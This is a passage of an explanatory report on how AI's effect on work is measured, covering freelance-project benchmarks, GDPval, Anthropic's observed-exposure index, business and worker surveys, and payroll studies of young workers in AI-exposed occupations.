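Early reports, including the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers could finish. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, later gave 15.8%. Most likely, the testers completed the remaining projects after the government lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 succeeded on three of them, which would bring its total from 35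 out of 218 to 38 out of 240.

The usual measure of sampling error for a share *p* of *n* projects is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For Fable 5 this is about 2.4 percentage points. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five projects, too few to say which is better. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8, which is unlikely to be luck. This calculation treats the 240 projects as a random draw from a larger pool of similar work, so it doesn't include error from how the researchers chose them.

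Some of the rise since launch comes from giving agents more time, tools and feedback. In the first round, agents had an hour by default, and the average attempt cost $2.34. By July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second AI agent also criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the original agent revised it.

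It's unclear how much this helped. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, suspect that the first round understated what the models could do, but they also report that the longer time limit and additional software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both used the July equipment, though Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project rather than $50, mainly because it costs more to run.

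The budget of $150 per attempt is large compared with the median project price of $200. If every attempt cost the full amount, Fable 5 would use about $950 of computing for each project it completed acceptably, and someone would still have to pick out the successes. The $950 figure is an upper limit, because most attempts finish within the budget and a client could save money by using AI only for the kinds of project it does well.

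The index's measure of savings, "autoflation", is the fall in the total price of all 240 projects if clients use AI wherever it succeeds at a lower cost than a person. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which clients also have to pay if they can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed.

### Why GDPval gives a much higher score

GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, gives a very different impression. Brand and Burnham explain that OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and identified 44 occupations in which people work mostly digitally. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet and find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation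 firm must turn two field reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim.

Expert evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie. By February 2026, the top model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%. The combined 74% is the figure most comparable to the automation rate, which also counts work that is only as good as the professional's.

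OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal version of the test with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on v2 than the previous model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That gain can't be added to the 74% because the 74% comes from the original test.

The difference between the two tests isn't due to newer models. GPT-5.2 took both, although with different settings:

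| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts wrote them for the test |
| Typical output | 3D models, images, video, audio | Text, spreadsheets and other office files |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| GPT-5.2's score | 2.5% | 71% |

The type of output probably explains most of the difference. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, which AI models do best. The Remote Labor Index leaves out much of that work and requires outputs that evaluators can assess by looking or listening. Current models are weak at checking their own visual work, especially when they must operate a graphical program to do it.

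The length of the projects is a less convincing explanation. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall as projects took people longer. Models could take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

The feasible share for the whole economy depends on how common each kind of work is, so neither score is that share. If half of all digital work resembled GDPval's tasks and half resembled the index's projects, GPT-5.2 could do about 37% of it. If nine tenths resembled GDPval's tasks and the rest resembled the index's projects, GPT-5.2 could do 64%.

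Other tests of valuable work give different scores. In February, the top score was 30% on APEX-Agents, a test built from tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that its designers deliberately made hard for AI. In November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* a top score of 12% on a test of fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. The change in a score on one fixed test is therefore more informative than its level, provided the testers also keep the equipment and judging standard the same.

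### Why a high score wouldn't mean automated occupations

Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as its scores on these tests improve. But they argue that even a near-perfect score would not show that AI could take over whole occupations, because the tasks are self-contained and well specified. Somebody has already decided what needs doing, collected the right files and removed everything irrelevant. The AI submits its work once, without asking what the client meant or responding to feedback.

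Much of an ordinary job consists of those missing steps. An employee has to work out what the manager wants, find the current version of a spreadsheet among several old ones, and know which company policy applies. Freelance projects need less of this background, so the Remote Labor Index is probably closer to real freelance work than GDPval is to a salaried job. Another problem with GDPval is that over half of its tasks rely on web research, and about 5% are set at a time that has since passed, so an AI asked to forecast the energy market for early 2025 may be able to look up what happened.

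If AI reached a near-perfect score, Brand and Burnham expect work would change much as programming already has. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking the results. This could greatly increase each worker's output without making the worker unnecessary.

A later Epoch study, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), tested some of what the self-contained tasks leave out. It gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers held them to the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average. The scores measure how well the models met each task's requirements, not the share of tasks they completed, and a person may still need to redo a research plan that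 meets two thirds of its requirements.

These results suggest that missing context is not a complete barrier, but they come from one small organisation whose staff study AI for a living. Most employers would probably find it harder to specify their work and judge the output.

### What happened to freelancers

Neither the Remote Labor Index nor GDPval measures whether clients use AI instead of hiring a person. Freelancers had already completed every project in the Remote Labor Index before AI attempted it. Measuring whether AI replaces freelancers requires hiring records.

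In a working paper released in June 2026, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the types of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate they asked for became more useful.

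The best score on the Remote Labor Index was only about 4% in March 2026. Demand for freelancers could fall even while scores are this low, because the index leaves out most writing and because a client may accept a worse result that costs almost nothing. A client can also use AI for part of a project and hire a freelancer for fewer hours. These uses of AI all reduce paid work, but the index doesn't count them as successes.

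AI also creates work for freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. New tasks may therefore replace some of the work that clients no longer buy, which a test based on a fixed set of old projects can't detect.

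## The share of work tasks on which AI is used

Companies that run AI models have records of what people ask the models to do. The affected share of 14% for the United States comes from one company's records. Calculating it from conversations takes several steps, some of which require considerable judgement.

### From conversations to tasks

Since 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The index covers ordinary chats, longer assignments in Claude Code (a programming tool) and Cowork, and requests that other companies' software sends to Claude through an application programming interface (API). Earlier reports used seven-day samples, but for the latest, released in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day.

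Claude does much of the classifying. Anthropic's researchers ask it specific questions about anonymised transcripts and build their measures from the answers, according to *Economic primitives*, the index's January report (Anthropic, 2026).

The researchers match conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's first method for doing this. Anthropic used clustering to build a tree of categories, and a language model searched down the tree for the task that fitted each conversation. For example, a request to repair a faulty spreadsheet macro might pass through computing and then programming before it reached the task of correcting errors in existing programs.

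Claude also sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use. In the June release, about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations were personal on weekdays, and just under half at weekends. The sorting is needed because O*NET has a task for almost anything, so personal conversations can match work tasks too. Recipe requests, for example, peak at 6 p.m., when most of the people asking are presumably making their own dinner, so they aren't evidence that professional cooks use AI.

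Finally, Claude classifies conversations as automation or augmentation. In automation, the user delegates the task with little or no further input. The user may give a single instruction, such as to translate a document, or ask for an edit and then send back corrections ("make it more casual"). In augmentation, the user works through the task with Claude. Korinek and colleagues report that about half of use on Claude's chat site and about three quarters of use through the API looks like automation.

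These labels describe only the conversation. If someone has Claude translate a contract and then spends the afternoon checking every clause, the index would still class the conversation as automation. The share of automated conversations is therefore higher than the automated share defined earlier, which counts only work that AI does without a worker.

The share also depends on which product people use. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions also score 0.37 points higher on average on a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself. About two thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more of the same tasks, and some of it remains when both products run the same model. Automation could therefore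 rise because users switch products, even if the AI doesn't improve or reach new tasks.

### How observed exposure works

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned these records into a score for each occupation, which they call observed exposure. A task counts towards the score only if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and if Claude's records from August and November 2025 show enough work-related use. Automated use counts in full and assistive use (augmentation) counts at half. The score for an occupation is then

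observed exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × weight of the task)

where the weight is 1 for a task with automated use, 0.5 for one with assistive use, and 0 for everything else.

The table works this out for an invented bookkeeper.

| Task | Hours a week | Work use of Claude | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 10 | Automated | 10 |
| Drafting monthly reports | 12 | Assistive | 6 |
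| Reconciling accounts | 10 | Too rare to count | 0 |
| Visiting clients | 8 | None | 0 |
| Total | 40 | | 16 |

The bookkeeper's observed exposure is 16/40, or 0.40, although the tasks on which people use Claude take up 22 of the 40 hours.

Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%. Customer service representatives come second, and data entry keyers score 67%. Occupations that score zero include cooks, lifeguards, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders, and together account for 30% of American workers.

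Korinek and colleagues average the scores over two groups of workers. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62.4% of workers and have an average score of 0.22. All other occupations average 0.01. The average for the whole workforce is therefore

0.624 × 0.22 + 0.376 × 0.01 ≈ 0.14

This is the 14% that serves as the affected share in their growth model.

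Assistive use counts at half, so the tasks included in the 14% figure take up more than 14% of working time, and would take up 28% if all the use were assistive. Korinek and colleagues consider 14% conservative because of this halving, because tasks on which AI is rarely used count as zero, and because the data are already old.

However, the score gives a task full weight even if people use AI for only a few instances of it. If Claude drafted one insurance letter in twenty and that was enough to pass the threshold, all the time people spend on insurance letters would count. A score of 75% for programmers therefore doesn't mean AI does three quarters of their work.

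Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves judgement calls, including how much use is "significant" and how much less assistive use should count. When they tried many other choices, the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This supports using the scores to compare occupations, such as programmers and cooks, but it doesn't show whether the overall level should be 14% or, say, 20%. For example, counting assistive use in full would raise the score of every occupation that has any, but could leave the ranking almost unchanged.

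Massenkoff and McCrory also compared the scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, so an occupation with a score of 75% would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with a score of zero. Ratings of what AI could do, taken alone, show no such relationship. The relationship with observed exposure is only weak support for the measure, because they say the bureau's past projections have added little to what extending existing trends would predict.

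### The gap between feasible and observed use

The ratings of what AI could do come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated individual O*NET tasks. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The additional software could, for example, look up information or process images. They assumed a model that could read only 2,000 words at a time and had no access to recent facts.

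Computer and mathematical occupations have an average rating of 94% but an observed exposure of 33%. The gap is much smaller for computer programmers, who belong to that group. Their observed exposure is 75% and no rating can exceed 100%, so the gap between what AI could speed up and what the records show is at most 25 points. Some other occupations in the group must have observed exposure below 33%.

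One of the tasks in the gap is authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. Eloundou and colleagues gave it the top rating, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed it up, but they have never seen Claude do it. They suggest that legal limits, software requirements and the need for a person to check the result can keep people from using AI on a feasible task. The model may also sometimes not be good enough.

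Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed exposure to grow until it covers all feasible tasks, but greater use alone wouldn't be enough. If people used Claude for every computer and mathematical task but always worked alongside it, observed exposure would reach at most 50%, short of the 94% rated feasible. To close the rest of the gap, people would have to delegate the tasks to Claude.

The ratings can overstate the share of tasks AI could feasibly take over, because halving the time a task takes is a lower bar than doing the whole task to a professional standard. They can also understate it, because they date from early 2023 and AI has improved a lot since. About 3% of Claude use is already on tasks rated 0, which observed exposure leaves out.

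For the June release, Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 users' answers to their usage records. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were higher than observed exposure but lower than the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Nearly six in ten expected the share to rise within a year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

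These people are far from typical workers. About 30% have computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of the American workforce, and only 12% are women. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied. Even among Claude users, people with at least 15 years of experience estimated the share of tasks AI could do at about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. The most common reason people gave for thinking AI would never do a task was that it lacks the judgement and knowledge of context that their work requires.

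### What firms and workers report

Surveys can include people who use other AI systems, or none. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Korinek and colleagues report that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and that these firms employed 32% of workers, because larger firms use AI more. In 23% of firms, workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in their own tasks.

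Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks whether they use it in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping. Figures from before and after the change aren't comparable, because a firm that used AI only to write advertisements could go from "no" to "yes" without doing anything differently.

Even with the new question, the share of firms that use AI is a poor guide to the share of tasks on which it is used. A firm with 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week counts as a user even if one clerk uses AI for only one of those 4,000 hours. Weighting by employment makes large firms count for more, but it still counts all 100 employees as working for an AI user. About 32% of workers are in AI-using firms. If half of them used AI, each for a tenth of their working time, AI would be involved in 0.32 × 0.5 ×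 0.1 = 1.6% of all working time. The half and the tenth are invented, but any plausible values give a result far below 32%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, likewise find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (2024) surveyed workers instead. Korinek and colleagues note that in this survey, generative AI use is concentrated in the same cognitive occupations as observed exposure. Asking workers avoids counting the 99 colleagues of the clerk who uses AI, but it can still count someone who has AI polish one email the same as someone who uses it all day. Surveys can also understate AI use because people tend to under-report it, which Somerstep and colleagues give as a reason to study chat records.

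A newer survey comes closer to measuring displacement because it covers work that has moved from a person to AI. Epoch AI's research page *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five American workers said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. The survey, published in August 2026, was conducted by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos among 1,106 employed adults and has a margin of error of a little over two points either way.

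This doesn't mean that a fifth of work has moved to AI. If each of those workers had previously handed two hours of work a week to coworkers, the total would be 1% of all working time, assuming a 40-hour week. The coworkers may also have taken on other work. But the figure leaves out tasks that people used to do themselves and now give to AI, which may well be more common.

| What the measure counts | Share | What is enough to be counted |
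|---|---|---|
| Firms, late 2025 (Census Bureau) | 18% | Some AI use in any business function |
| Workers in those firms, late 2025 (Census Bureau) | 32% | An employer that uses AI |
| Firms whose workers use generative AI, late 2025 (Census Bureau) | 23% | Some workers who use it in their own tasks |
| Workers, August 2026 (Epoch AI and Ipsos) | About 20% | AI doing some work the person once gave to someone else |
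| Working time, late 2025 (Massenkoff and McCrory) | 14% | A task with significant work use of Claude, with assistive use at half |

### An independent attempt with public chats

Observed exposure uses data on Claude's users to represent everyone who uses AI. If lawyers preferred another company's assistant, legal work would look less affected than it is, and Claude's popularity with programmers probably makes programming look more affected. Outsiders can't check this from the conversations because Anthropic keeps them private.

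Somerstep and colleagues built their Open Source Economic Index from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with various versions of ChatGPT. They kept about 1.67 million distinct conversations in English, and a language model classified 47% of them (789,768) as relevant to work. A model then summarised each request. The researchers found the three O*NET tasks closest in meaning to each summary, and another model removed any that didn't match. About 85% of the work-related conversations were matched to at least one task.

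Both indexes show AI use concentrated in broadly similar fields, including programming and the arts, and both show surprisingly little use in legal services, given that this is office work. The Open Source Economic Index shows the most use in the arts, while Anthropic's shows the most in computing. It also shows more use in protective services, the category for police officers and guards, because that category includes a translation task and ordinary translation requests were counted there.

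The two indexes differ much more on the share of each occupation's tasks for which people use AI. Anthropic's first index paper estimated that people used AI for at least 75% of the tasks in about 4% of occupations. Somerstep and colleagues found this in only 0.4%. Part of the difference could come from the data. Somerstep and colleagues had fewer conversations, so rare tasks were less likely to appear. They lowered the threshold for counting a task, but nobody knows whether they lowered it by the right amount. Many of their conversations also involved older models such as GPT-3.5, and the conversations came from people who had accepted free access to ChatGPT. The tenfold difference therefore doesn't reliably measure the error in Anthropic's estimate, but it shows how much such figures depend on the sample and the threshold.

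Somerstep and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the tasks they had found, by giving Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, almost 5,000 simulated assignments in nine occupations. It generally followed the right sequence of steps but made only about 60% of the required calls to software tools correctly. Even so, the share of assignments it could carry out was higher than the share of tasks that appeared in the usage data, which fits the gap between feasible and observed use in Anthropic's data. However, Kimi K2.5 also wrote the assignments and simulated the software tools, and a language model graded the results.

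Both indexes use language models to classify what conversations are about, so the Open Source Economic Index could share some of the same errors even though it is independent of Anthropic's data. Adding more conversations wouldn't average out a systematic mistake, such as classifying a student's exercise as professional work.

### Whose work the records show

Usage records show what tasks AI is used for, but they don't reliably show the user's occupation. Managers made up 23% of the people in Anthropic's survey, while management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for work other than management. If a restaurant manager has Claude build a booking system, the conversation adds to the measured exposure of programmers. The record doesn't show whether the restaurant would otherwise have hired a programmer or kept using a paper diary.

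Researchers need other data to find out what happens to workers. Massenkoff and McCrory used a government household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and among those with none. They found no clear difference in how unemployment had changed in the two groups since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Unemployment figures would also leave out young people who never get hired and go back to school instead, so payroll records are a useful complement.

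For *Working with AI*, a November 2026 report, Anthropic's researchers interviewed 58 of its business customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. According to a Japanese-language summary by HeadTopics (2026), a news aggregator, only two of them had cut jobs because of automation. About two thirds said they had hired fewer people because of AI, nine had cut back on outside contractors, and ten had hired more people because of it. The customers aren't a representative sample, and some may have been reluctant to tell a supplier about layoffs. But if firms first adjust by hiring less, most of the people who lose work to AI are people who were never hired, and firms' AI usage records don't show them.

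## Employment of young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records can reveal a drop in hiring indirectly, because the number of people in an occupation shrinks when employers stop replacing those who leave. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses such records to look for early effects of AI on American workers. It finds that by June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed occupations.

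### The payroll data

The records come from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. The three Stanford economists study full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Because the set of firms is fixed, ADP gaining or losing customers does not look like a change in employment, but the sample leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. A second sample follows firms from 2018 to show trends from before the pandemic.

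The study ranks occupations by 2023 ratings of how much a language model could speed up each task, then divides them into five groups. The most exposed group includes software developers, and the least exposed includes manual labourers and cleaners. Within each group, the study tracks employment in six age bands. Older workers serve as a comparison, because a slump in demand for software should hurt 45-year-old programmers as well as 23-year-olds.

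The sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and AI-exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and the economists fill these gaps from the same worker's other records where they can.

### What the 19% gap compares

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group of occupations | +4% |
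| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | About +10% |

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. If it had grown by 10% in both, the more exposed occupations would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 89 they actually had, a shortfall of 19%.

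The measure can count a person's choice of occupation twice, as a loss to the more exposed group and a gain to the less exposed one. Suppose each group starts with 100 workers, and ten people who would have become programmers become physiotherapy assistants instead. The more exposed group then has 90 workers and the less exposed group 110, so the first is 18% smaller even though everyone still has a job. In the actual data, growth in the less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in the more exposed ones, so total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 2%.

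The gap also involves few workers. Workers in this age band make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 in those groups is therefore at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). That is near the top of the range of displaced shares in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, but the similar size doesn't show that AI caused the shortfall.

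Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find no evidence of widespread job displacement. The most exposed occupations grew slightly more slowly than the rest, which they call a possible mild slowdown. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve similarly describe the labour market effects so far as "small and somewhat mixed".

The employment gap arose because employers have hired fewer young workers into the most exposed occupations since 2022. Over the same period, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs in these occupations has fallen, by at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. Base salaries have hardly adjusted, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the most exposed occupations.

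### From 13% to 19%

The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) raised the estimate to 16% in November. Employment among young software developers was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, according to Observer's *A.I. Takes Biggest Toll on White-Collar Workers in Their 20s* (2025).

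The 19% figure isn't directly comparable with the 13% and 16% figures, which control for shocks to individual firms. Without that control, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

To control for firm shocks, the economists include a separate effect for each firm in each month. If a software company loses customers and cuts employment in every occupation by 10%, this effect absorbs the cut, so the estimate uses only differences between more and less exposed jobs within the company. The method can't remove a shock that affects only one occupation.

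These within-firm estimates have become less stable. In August 2025, the relative decline was 11.7 log points for the most exposed group and 10.5 for the next group (a log point is roughly 1%). With the same rules for selecting firms, the current data give 5.3 and 12.8, and the first is no longer statistically significant. With looser rules, the estimates are 6.8 and 11.3, both statistically significant. The estimates are sensitive to two changes in data preparation: Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the link between ADP's occupation codes and the exposure ratings, and they filled in missing codes.

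The new headline figure has the advantage of avoiding such modelling choices, but it also reflects whatever happened to particular firms, and the within-firm results no longer follow the ranking of exposure. If AI explained the decline, one would expect employment in the most exposed group to fall at least as much as in the next most exposed group.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the main employment trends by age and exposure every month. It can quickly show whether the gap is widening, but the trends alone don't show why.

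### Where AI automates and where it assists

The most direct evidence of AI's role comes from separating occupations by how people use AI in them. The economists measure this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies Claude conversations as automation or augmentation. They estimate how employment growth varies with each kind of use and with total use.

For workers aged 22–25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that were one standard deviation higher in automation. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26–30 and smaller still for older workers. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but at ages 41–49 it was associated with employment growth about 2 points higher. Results were similar with later Claude data.

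Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But an occupation in which people delegate a lot to Claude may differ from others in many ways.

One possible reason only the young are affected is that new graduates rely on codified knowledge, the kind that textbooks contain and language models learn from. Experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, such as how to calm a difficult client. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had a language model score 7,514 job titles on both kinds of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, but this relationship was no longer significant once they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation.

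### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for that hiring. To test these explanations, the economists compare the most and least exposed groups directly, using the firms they can follow from 2018. The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the economists' standard errors.

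| What the comparison accounts for | Gap in employment growth at ages 22–25, in percentage points | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates do not seem to explain the employment gap, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software or consulting. However, the gap kept growing after rates began to fall.

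Over-hiring explains some of the decline but not most of it. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell back to its starting level by November 2022. A correction for over-hiring should have ended there, but relative employment fell another 17 points. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly. This also counts against explaining the decline by a 2022 tax change that stopped American companies from deducting software development costs immediately.

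Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because controlling for the share of graduates in an occupation halves the gap. If something other than AI hurt graduates, the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. The Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) discusses one such possibility, the loss of learning and social skills during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, the share of graduates is itself a sign of exposure, and controlling for it removes part of AI's effect.

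Among occupations with few college graduates, young people's employment also fell in the more exposed ones, so poorer college education can't explain the whole decline.

### Remote work

Occupations that score high for AI exposure are also easy to do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that earlier studies blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Beginners who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, which makes experienced workers more attractive to hire.

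The two economists studied 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. On their own, AI exposure and remote work predict the decline about equally well. An increase of two standard deviations in either is associated with a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share.

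The rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by remote work have a correlation of 0.77, so AI exposure would appear to predict the decline even if remote work alone were responsible. Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, which relies on occupations that score high on one and low on the other. The effect of remote work hardly changed, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Remote work shifted about one in 20 financial analyst hires from a junior to a senior worker, relative to hiring of construction carpenters.

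Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than otherwise similar firms. No equivalent data on firms' actual use of AI exist at that scale. This could make the comparison between remote work and AI unfair, because the remote-work measure reflects what employers offered, while the AI measure reflects only what a model might do. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result.

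Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's payroll records and got the opposite result. By 2025, one standard deviation more AI exposure went with a 1.1-point fall in the junior share of hires since 2019, and accounting for remote work increased the fall to 1.5 points. The two teams define "junior" differently, one by job title and work history and the other by age, and payroll records cover different people from résumés. The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. In the ADP data, the effect was already 0.6 points in 2018, so the fall measured from that year would be only about 0.9 points.

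Remote work fits the timing of the first part of the decline better than AI does. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. But Lambert and Schindler, whose chart he uses elsewhere to make this point, date the break to late 2022. Even in September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*.

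Few firms could have replaced many juniors with AI that early. The *Canaries* study's own follow-up, from February 2026, is less definite about the starting date and allows that meaningful effects of AI might have begun as late as 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates* (2026).

The continued widening since 2025 fits AI better than remote work, because AI use was rising while the shift to remote work was already years old. The two causes may also be connected. Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate pieces of routine work that machines could read. Remote work would then have made it easier for AI to take over those pieces.

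### Studies that find little or no effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked Danish workers whether they used AI, rather than relying on exposure ratings. They linked these representative surveys to official labour records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, as Lambert and Schindler report. This is strong evidence against large early effects on people who already had jobs. It is less informative about the *Canaries* result, because people who aren't hired have no job in which to use AI, and the findings extend only to late 2024.

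A more recent paper, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), studies new graduates using the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when the latest graduates were looking for work. Fairlie and Wu thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show up. But unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees.

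The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have stopped looking. Including them raised graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but even this broader rate did not increase significantly in summer 2026. Fairlie and Wu looked at occupations and found some evidence of a link between unemployment and remote work.

These results are compatible with the 19% gap, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but now works in a hotel still counts as employed. In June 2026, 5.7% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.1% of all workers, according to KERA News (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen over the last three years among young people without degrees, although they are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

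The ADP sample may also exaggerate the change in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the sample grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, the difference was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial firms, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than less exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the discrepancy, and young people may also have found exposed jobs at employers outside the ADP sample.

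### Why jobs and displaced tasks can move separately

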